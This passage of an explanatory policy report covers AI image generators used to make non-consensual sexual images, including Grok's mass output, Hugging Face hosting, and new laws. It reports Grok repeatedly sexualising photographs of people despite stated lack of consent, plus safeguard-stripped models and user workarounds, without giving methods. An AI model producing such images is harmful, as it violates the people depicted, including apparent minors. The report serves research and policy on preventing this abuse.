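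AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of a sample of some 20,000 pictures from the last week of December showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women. AI Forensics also found that about 8,500 users had requested the pictures in that sample. According to The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of the same size from a slightly later period and classed about 65% of the pictures as sexualised.

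The most widely quoted estimate is that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised pictures between December 29 and January 9, including 23,000 that probably showed minors (OECD, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, 2026). Over 12 days, that averages more than 10,000 an hour, which is above the highest hourly count. The hourly counts may have missed pictures, or the larger estimate may use a broader definition of "sexualised".

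If the 3 million figure was scaled up from the campaign group's sample, the 23,000 figure is based on only about 100 pictures, and on judgements of age from appearance. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, which is more certain than the evidence allows. But the abuse was enormous by any of these estimates. A New York Times article in the records of the US House of Representatives (2026) compares it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. At the rate Oh measured, Grok produced 43,000 sexualised pictures in less than seven hours, although a still picture takes less work than a video.

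### What xAI changed

The first change came on January 9, when users on X began to see messages that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit pictures with Grok. The separate Grok app stayed free (Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026)). Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the subscription requirement merely made the abuse profitable. The requirement probably also put off casual users and tied each request to a paying account.

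On January 14, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. DW reports that the block also applied to paying subscribers. X also introduced restrictions in places where such pictures are illegal.

These changes had a large effect on X. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's pictures on the platform that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to under 10% by January 13–14. X didn't announce its block until January 14, so much of the fall probably came from the paywall or from changes that X had not yet made public. Grok's operator greatly reduced this form of abuse within about two weeks by changing the service for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can't make such changes to copies that people have already downloaded.

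AI Forensics reports that the Grok app and website could still produce full nudity and sexual acts. It also reports that, on January 19, it was still finding pictures of people who appeared to be minors.

Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test in which Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and said that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, a fall that could be due to chance. In 31 of the 45 mid-January requests that Grok fulfilled, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test does not show how Grok handled such requests.

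Later checks also found gaps. A reporter for The Verge found that Grok still readily undressed men in photographs, and that its website didn't require an account (Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*). In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported on an investigation that found explicit pictures still on Grok's site. That finding is about what the company hosts, and some of the pictures may have been old.

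The company says it tightened its protections promptly, and that it suspends accounts and notifies the police when people try to get around them. Virginia and Oregon sued it in November 2026. Virginia alleges that the company's January statements were misleading because people could still make such pictures through the app and website, and that the company was slow to act when users openly shared ways around the remaining limits. No court has ruled on these claims. Both lawsuits draw heavily on news reports, so they add little independent evidence to the tests above.

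### Why other closed services did better

Reuters sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama chatbot, and all three refused to produce any pictures. Meta publishes the weights of many Llama models, but the reporters used Meta's own service. The requests were plain and openly stated the lack of consent, so the refusals are evidence of resistance to casual misuse but not to persistent attempts. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) found that people can still get past the safeguards of current OpenAI and Google image models, though only in a minority of tests.

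The difference between Grok and its rivals came largely from company policy. xAI advertised a "spicy" mode, and Kamachee and colleagues describe Grok as almost the only leading closed video service to deliberately allow sexual content. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users. She also found that X's three annual risk reports to the European Union never assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of CSAM low risk.

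A closed service also makes offenders easier to find, if the operator or the public can see what they do. *Grok'd*, from the research group Centre for Information Resilience, used posts collected from X on January 7 to identify the accounts responsible for much of the abuse. It found at least partial location data for 20 of the most prolific accounts. xAI's logs should contain more. But a service that lets people edit photographs without an account loses much of this advantage.

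### Comparing Grok with open-weight models

Kamachee and colleagues also compared Grok's video generator with open-weight video models, using Reddit data from November 2025, before the mass misuse began. As with their other results, they divided each model's presence in sexual forums by its presence in general ones. But they give two different ratios for the open-weight models:

| Model | Ratio in the main table | Ratio in the footnote about Grok |
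|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.39 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 1.04 |
| Grok Imagine | Not included | 0.58 |

It would be a mistake to compare Grok's 0.58, from the footnote, with Wan's 2.54, from the main table, because the two probably use different scales. Both footnote figures for open-weight models are about 55% of the corresponding figures in the main table. The footnote may calculate its ratios from raw numbers of search results instead of each model's share of the total. If so, Grok's ratio would be about 1.06 on the main table's scale, meaning it was about equally prominent in both kinds of forum.

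Grok ranks below both open-weight models whichever scale is right, but it already accounted for 12.7% of the results in the sexual forums, a large share for one closed service. The ratio also describes what people discussed on Reddit, not how many people they harmed. A few weeks later, Grok was producing thousands of sexualised pictures an hour. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that closed models in general are safer.

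### What does release add?

People can misuse a released model heavily without its release adding much harm, if they would otherwise have used something else. Suppose 100 people make abusive pictures with a released model, and 70 of them would have used another tool if the model had stayed private. The release then accounts for 30 of the abusers, not 100. Kapoor and colleagues call this added harm the marginal risk of release, and they propose six steps for assessing it:

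1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models increase the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the increase.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven published studies of different kinds of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may still be correct, but on their own they don't establish that open-weight models add to the risk.

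The result depends heavily on which alternatives the release is compared with. If a closed service with weak safeguards appears and 95 of the 100 people could use that instead, the marginal risk of release falls from 30 abusers to 5, although nobody is safer. A low marginal risk may only mean that the alternatives are also easy to misuse. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their test doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

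#### Intimate fakes

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to NCII and found a considerable marginal risk. Older tools were already widely used. By 2020, a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised pictures of women with earlier AI methods. Open-weight models could also be fine-tuned to reproduce a particular person's likeness, and people without technical skills could use the results. Existing defences, such as a scheme that coordinates the removal of known pictures across platforms, act only after someone has made the picture.

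That analysis dates from early 2024 and assumes that closed services can enforce their limits. But in early January 2026, released weights added little for someone who wanted one revealing picture of a classmate, because Grok would make it in moments. Released weights still add a great deal compared with ChatGPT or Gemini.

Released weights matter most to people who want explicit material, a reliable likeness of one person, or no record of what they did. This fits the evidence that CSAM offenders prefer open-weight models. So counting pictures can mislead. Grok may have produced more sexualised pictures in a few weeks than many open-weight models did, but its operator could limit what it generated, while an adapter trained to reproduce a particular woman's likeness remains usable for as long as someone keeps a copy.

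#### Watermark forgery

The marginal risk of forged watermarks is easier to assess. Without public weights, a forger would have to average thousands of watermarked images, which works only against some older watermarks. Released weights therefore provide most of what a forger needs.

Older versions of Stable Diffusion are already public and work well as proxies for several newer models, so withholding one more unrelated model would make little difference. A new release adds more risk if it closely resembles a closed service's model, especially if the same company runs both. All the evidence to date comes from laboratory tests, so the practical harm is uncertain and probably still small.

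#### Political deception

Released weights probably add less to political deception, because a campaign can already use photo-editing software, a real photograph with a false caption, or a closed service whose filters are unlikely to block a harmless-looking picture.

Defences against political deception also depend less on which tool was used. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about fraudulent emails, which spam filters can catch whether a person or an AI wrote them. Journalists can likewise check whether an event took place, and a social media platform can limit a network of fake accounts, without knowing which model made a picture.

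But the evidence for a low marginal risk is thin. Musser (2023), the disinformation study that Kapoor and colleagues assessed, did not cover existing defences or give evidence of marginal risk. The known cases may also understate the role of open-weight models.

### Does one more release matter?

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which lets every developer claim that its own release adds little because good open-weight models already exist. They compare abusive imagery with film and music piracy. Determined people can always find pirated copies, but research they cite found that removing links to them from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. They expect similar obstacles to work against intimate fakes, because many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill.

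The comparison with piracy is only suggestive. A person who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, but there is no legal substitute for a sexual picture of a classmate. Obstacles might therefore work better than they do against piracy, because people give up, or worse, because people search harder. The broader argument is still sound that a release can add harm by being better, cheaper or easier to use than earlier models, even if it makes nothing new possible. The surge of new celebrity adapters after the release of FLUX is consistent with this.

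Early choices can also have lasting effects. Kamachee and colleagues cite LAION, the source of Stable Diffusion's training pictures. It was released in March 2022, researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024. By then, developers had trained many models on the original, and people still use some of them.

### The benefits claimed for open weights

The marginal-risk test covers only the risks of releasing a model. Kapoor and colleagues also describe the benefits, starting with independent research. Outside researchers need the weights for several kinds of safety and security work, and they need the same version to remain available so that others can repeat their experiments. Operators of closed models regularly withdraw old versions, and their filters can block legitimate research that has to produce harmful output to study it.

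Research on image generators supports this claim. Nearly all the tests of concept erasure, protective perturbations and watermark forgery in the earlier sections used Stable Diffusion or FLUX, and most could not have been run through a closed service. Some of that research also helps attackers, but without it developers would have less reason to doubt safeguards that seem to work in ordinary use.

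Researchers can't examine everything about a model with its weights alone. For example, to find out whether its biases come from its training images, they need the images, which developers rarely publish. A developer could give selected researchers private access to the weights instead of publishing them. This would avoid most of the misuse, but the developer would choose who examined its model.

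Open weights also offer privacy. A hospital can fine-tune a model on patients' scans without sending them to another company, and an individual can edit family photographs without uploading them. The same privacy protects people who make abusive pictures, and no technical measure can deny it to them alone. Businesses can also get this privacy by licensing unreleased weights, as Black Forest Labs allows, but individuals can't.

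Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open weights spread the power to decide what a model may do. With closed models, a few companies decide for everyone, and their choices can be odd. *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the Guardian found chatbots from OpenAI, Google and xAI often removed religious head coverings from simulated portraits but refused some requests to remove dresses. A group that runs its own model can set stricter rules for its own service, but those rules don't bind anyone else who has the weights, and the person in a photograph has no say in what any model may do.

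The economic case is mixed. Open weights let small companies build products without training a model from scratch, which increases competition. Kapoor and colleagues note that this doesn't reduce concentration among chip makers, and that developers of open-weight models usually lack the user feedback that operators of closed ones collect. They also expect open models to make AI systems more varied, so that a single flaw affects fewer of them. Image generators are a counterexample, because many open and closed models have reused the same few public autoencoders.

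Kamachee and colleagues, who document much of the abuse, think that powerful open-weight models are probably inevitable and that developers can prevent a substantial part of the harm without keeping every capable model closed. They don't conclude that open-weight models do more harm than good.

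## What can hosting sites and lawmakers do after release?

Nobody can recall downloaded copies of the weights, even if the developer withdraws the official file. Hosting sites and lawmakers can still act on newer models, the sites that distribute them, the applications built on them, and the people who make or share abusive images. Such action can probably stop many casual users. But hosting sites have enforced their own rules unevenly, and the laws that cover model developers are too new to judge their effect.

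### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai hosted tens of thousands of models of real people before it banned them in May 2025. Much of the pressure came from payment companies. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off by Credit Card Processor*, the site lost its card processor and stopped taking card payments on May 23. Users could no longer start memberships or buy Buzz, the site's currency for generating images. Civitai announced the ban at about the same time and attributed it partly to new AI rules in the United States and Europe, as Maiberg reports in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow to the Nonconsensual...* (2025).

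Payment companies can force a site to change within days, but the changes can also affect lawful content. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes this pressure on Tensor.Art, a site that hosts models. Tensor.Art restricted pornographic models in general as well as models of celebrities, which affected people who made lawful adult content. The pressure also works only on sites that take money, so it would not reach a free archive run by volunteers.

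Civitai's users had time to save the banned models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, they began organising on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when Civitai indicated that it would change its rules because of payment pressure. Civitai then gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before removing their models. Other users downloaded more than 5,000 of them and reuploaded them to Hugging Face.

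After the ban, someone new who wanted a model of a particular person probably still had fewer to choose from and had to look in more places. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 celebrity variants on Civitai up to the end of 2024, about seven times as many as reappeared on Hugging Face. The two counts cover different sets of models, however, and people also kept copies on their own computers and on at least one archive site. In the week the ban was announced, Maiberg expected it to hamper the making of such pictures significantly, "at least temporarily". A later search by Kamachee and colleagues found more than 29,000 suspicious models on the two sites, which suggests that many were still available.

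### Models that people download from Hugging Face

Hugging Face lets people download model files and run tools on its computers. For a downloadable model, the site can only refuse to host the file, delete it or restrict who can download it.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors, but the company has often acted only after complaints. In July 2025, the news site Transformer asked it about models that people could use to make sexual fakes of teenage celebrities. A spokeswoman replied that anyone who knew of such content should report it, and didn't say whether the company looked for it on its own (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn of teenage celebrities?*). After Transformer sent a list of links, the company removed only some of the models. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that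 some models of real people stayed up for nearly five months despite several removal requests.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, obtained a stronger commitment from Hugging Face, which changed its terms of service after talks about compliance. Under the new terms, which eSafety announced in November 2025, everyone who uploads a model must take steps to keep people from using it to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face has to enforce the terms only when it learns of a breach, which gives it little reason to look hard for breaches. If it learns of one and doesn't enforce the terms, eSafety can take action against it. As eSafety describes them, the new terms don't specifically cover intimate fakes of adults.

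Enforcement still looked patchy in 2026. In July, a researcher at the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, told WIRED that dozens of models naming real people were still on the site. Some had sample pictures that were suggestive but not nude, which he took as an attempt to avoid attention. In November, Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could...* (2026) that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but still hosted many others whose safeguards had been stripped out. Those weren't image models, but the site seems to have handled them the same way, by removing individual files when someone complained.

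Hugging Face hosts more than 2.9 million models, so its staff can't examine each one. Automated inspection of adapters could help with screening, though it produces false alarms.

### Tools that run on Hugging Face's computers

Hugging Face also hosts about 1.5 million "Spaces", small applications that people use in a web browser. A Space often runs an open-weight model, but its users don't control the computer running the model. Hugging Face could therefore monitor, restrict or shut down a Space much as the operator of a closed model can, which makes weak safeguards harder to excuse on Spaces than on downloads.

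Bouchaud and Semenzin examined these tools in *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. On June 25, 2026, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any check on the finished picture, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph. Most of the Spaces with a check used Stable Diffusion's original safety filter. The audit covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from Senator Margaret Wood Hassan published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, so about 15 had a filter.

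An audit of source code can miss some safeguards, since a model may have been trained to refuse certain requests, or a Space may send requests to an outside service that filters them. So Bouchaud and Semenzin also tested the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and one plainly worded request to undress them. Seven of the nine returned a fake nude. The researchers didn't try to get round any safeguards, so the test shows what a person with no skill could do. Because it covers only nine prominent models on one day, it can't give a reliable failure rate for all Spaces.

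The third part of the study measured what people wanted from such tools. The researchers put their own image-editing Spaces online for a week and recorded what users submitted. The Spaces generated nothing and returned an error message to every user. The researchers didn't advertise them for sexual content and logged no accounts or internet addresses. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages.

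| Submissions | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All, after removing duplicates | 100% | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all | 790 |
| Asked to undress or sexualise the person pictured | 83% of sexual ones | 655 |
| Targeted an apparent minor | 6.7% of sexual ones | 53 |
| Showed a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all | 39 |

Women were the targets in 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Few of the targets were public figures, which fits the evidence that most targets are now private individuals, although the researchers couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

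Spaces advertised for sexual content would attract more sexual requests, so Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, but it could still be too high for ordinary Spaces. The researchers could remove exact duplicates but couldn't count people, so someone who reworded a request after an error message would be counted more than once. If users with sexual requests retried more often than users who wanted a background removed, their requests would be over-represented. People whom ChatGPT or Gemini has refused may also be more likely to try an unfamiliar tool. A language model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked only a subset by hand. Even if the true share were half as large, it would be a serious problem for a general-purpose site.

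#### The company's reply

Hugging Face didn't answer WIRED's detailed questions before the magazine first published its article about the study. According to Hassan's letter, dated two days later, the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It had also reportedly said that it wasn't technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform, but Bouchaud had told WIRED that the company could easily filter what goes into and comes out of a system.

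The company's objection is partly valid, because each Space is a program written by its own author, so prompts and pictures probably don't all pass through one point in a standard format. But Hugging Face could test popular Spaces from the outside, as a user would, and suspend those that produce fake nudes, instead of building a universal filter. On August 5, 2026, AI Forensics announced a prototype that performs this test automatically, and said it had already found Spaces able to make them. How well this would work on the whole site depends on the test's error rate and on whether authors could make a Space behave differently during a test.

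Suspending a Space doesn't remove the model behind it. Someone can copy the code, download the weights and run both at home. But that takes more skill and better hardware than opening a web page, and many of the people in the AI Forensics experiment may have had neither.

The study quickly drew political attention. Hassan asked the company how many Spaces it had identified and removed, and what prevented it from filtering. In France, the high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA capables de créer des images dénudées* (2026).

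### Whom the laws bind

A law can apply to the person who makes or shares a picture, the application that produces it, the site that hosts the picture or the model, or the developer of the model. Most laws on fake intimate pictures first addressed the pictures themselves, and some newer ones also cover the tools used to make them.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
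| EU ban under the AI Act | Companies that supply AI systems in the EU, and people who use them for NCII | Systems designed to make NCII or CSAM, or without reasonable safeguards against it | Applies since December 2, 2026 |
| EU Directive 2024/1385 | People who make and publish sexual fakes | Making a fake and then making it public | Member states have until June 2027 to adopt it |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal part | People who publish intimate pictures or threaten to | Real and AI-generated pictures | In force since May 2025 |
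| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal part | Sites and apps that mainly host users' content | Removing such pictures on request | Applies since May 19, 2026 |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Developers and providers of image generators | Generators used for deepfakes that lack reasonable safeguards | Enacted April 2025 |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | People who make, hold or supply such tools; platforms | Image generators made for CSAM; removing intimate pictures | Passed in 2026 |

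#### The European ban and open-weight developers

The European Parliament approved a ban on "nudification" systems on June 16, 2026, as part of a package of amendments to the AI Act, and the European Commission has confirmed that the ban now applies. Bouchaud and Semenzin explain that it covers systems designed to create non-consensual sexual content and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The second category matters more for open-weight models because developers usually present them as general-purpose tools.

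The AI Act's ban still applies to a system published under an open-source licence, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems excludes prohibited practices. But the Act distinguishes between a model and a system, and according to its preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A developer that publishes only weights could therefore argue that it hasn't supplied a system. The argument is weaker for a developer that also offers a working demonstration, and weaker still for someone who turns the weights into an app.

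AI Forensics argues that a ban on apps will miss the point because the tools are available further up the supply chain (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). The rule on missing safeguards partly addresses this, since a Space is a working application and could count as a system. It is less clear whether the Space's author, the model's developer or Hugging Face would be responsible, or what counts as a reasonable safeguard in a model that users can modify. The ban has applied only since December 2, so courts have had no time to settle either question.

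Directive 2024/1385 requires EU countries to criminalise creating sexual fakes of a person and then making them public. It does not cover fakes that are kept private, though national law may go further.

#### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025 (Rosenfeld and Myers, *2025 Take It Down Act Seeks To Rein in Both Real and...*, 2025). The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of someone without their consent, whether the picture is real or AI-generated. Offenders can get up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor (McCarter, *Abusive images are posted on an online platform*). Threatening to publish a picture is also a crime, which matters because offenders use fakes for blackmail.

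The Take It Down Act gave platforms a year to set up a procedure for removing non-consensual intimate pictures, and they must now take one down within 48 hours of a valid request. Skadden's *'Take It Down Act' Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* (2025) explains that the requirement covers public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' content, as well as sites designed to publish such pictures.

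A model-hosting site might count as such a forum. If so, it would have to remove an abusive sample picture from a model's page, but the Act's removal duty covers only pictures, not the adapters that can produce them. A woman could therefore have the sample picture removed while the adapter that reproduces her likeness stayed online. The Act also doesn't stop anyone from publishing a model, or from making a fake of an adult and keeping it private.

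#### Arkansas Act 827

A clause in the Arkansas law, quoted by Kamachee and colleagues, lets the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator that someone used to make deepfakes if it "did not have reasonable safeguards in place". This gives developers a reason to take precautions before release, while they can still change the model.

It is again unclear what "reasonable" means for open weights. A lenient court might accept a filter included in the download, though users can delete it. A stricter court might expect the developer to filter the training data or train the model to suppress abusive output. No known safeguard survives enough fine-tuning, so a court that demanded a permanent one would in effect prohibit the release of capable models. A court could more sensibly ask whether the developer used the best methods available and tested them against fine-tuning,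 which none of the ten video model developers surveyed by Kamachee and colleagues reported doing.

Rules for developers also have drawbacks. Kamachee and colleagues point out that staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access and fixes problems along the way, is harder for small companies and academics than for large firms. A model needs nearly the same abilities to make consensual sexual content as to make NCII, and some countries may protect consensual content as free expression.

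#### British law on tools made for abuse

The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, created an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create CSAM. The maximum penalty was five years in prison. The definition included information in electronic form, so it could cover an adapter as well as a complete program. A general-purpose model wouldn't normally qualify, even if offenders misused it, because nobody had made or adapted it for that purpose.

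This approach fits the way offenders work, since they often rely on adapters trained for abuse. It also lets police act against someone who has such a file even if they find no pictures made with it. The bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Offences in a British Act can come into force later than the Act itself, so anyone relying on this one should check its final wording and start date. According to the *Non-consensual Intimate Image Takedown Policy* of Fanvue, a subscription site for creators, the Act also amended the Online Safety Act 2023 to require platforms to remove intimate pictures.

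#### Enforcement across borders

All these laws are easiest to enforce against identifiable people and companies with a presence in the country concerned. An Arkansas lawsuit has little effect on an anonymous modifier abroad, and several leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Police can still pursue people for what they do with a model, whoever made it. In early 2025, Europol announced 25 arrests linked to a group that distributed AI-generated CSAM. WIRED reports that American authorities have also seized websites that hosted sexual deepfakes.

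### Are safeguards pointless once one unsafe model is public?

The "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument against restraint in new releases also applies to safeguards added late. By this reasoning, if one capable, unsafe model is already public, abusers can keep using it, so safeguards elsewhere burden honest users without protecting anyone.

The argument assumes that people who would misuse a model can find an unsafe one, run it and get satisfactory results. That is true of skilled offenders. But Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image...*, found that technically skilled makers tend to gather on forums such as 4chan, while less skilled users are more active on others, such as Reddit. Every extra step gives these less skilled users a reason to give up.

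Kamachee and colleagues' main evidence for such obstacles is the research on piracy. Besides the 11–14% rise in legal sales after search engines removed links, they cite a finding that people moved towards legal sources when search engines only ranked piracy sites lower. The pirated copies were still available in both cases, but fewer people made the effort to find them.

Piracy is a useful comparison because it also depends on a few skilled suppliers who serve a large public, and obstacles reduced demand even though those suppliers kept working. But the piracy studies measured a shift to legal alternatives, which NCII doesn't have, so they can't show how much NCII a similar measure would prevent.

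The more serious objection to making models harder to download is that a single website can remove all the obstacles at once. Suppose 1,000 people want a fake nude of someone they know, and 900 of them would give up if they had to install software and find a model. If one of the remaining 100 opens a cheap website that makes the images, most of the 900 can use it. Obstacles to downloading a model therefore achieve little unless hosts, payment companies and police also keep such websites scarce.

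Hosting sites and lawmakers have so far failed to stop undressing services. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* describes these services as "as entrenched as ever" two years after the first school cases, despite progress such as the closure of the Mr. Deepfakes forum. Hugging Face hosted users' posts that compared the services by price and quality, which Bouchaud and Semenzin liken to a shopping guide. But the services' continued popularity doesn't show that obstacles are ineffective, because free tools with no safeguards were still easy to find on a leading mainstream site in mid-2026.

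Later safeguards can also help because old models become less attractive. Celebrity adapters for FLUX surged while the Stable Diffusion ones still worked, which suggests that people wanted better pictures. If the next generation of models is harder to misuse and major sites refuse to host adapters of real people for it, abusers will have to settle for older models or do more of the work themselves. This advantage lasts only while unsafe models lag behind, so one careless release of a leading model can end it.

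Kamachee and colleagues give two further reasons for safeguards that don't stop everyone. Such safeguards reduce the number of explicit images that people generate by accident, and they make it easier to write laws against deliberate circumvention. Fine-tuning a model to undo its safeguards against CSAM is much stronger evidence of intent than downloading an ordinary image editor, which someone may do with no bad intentions.
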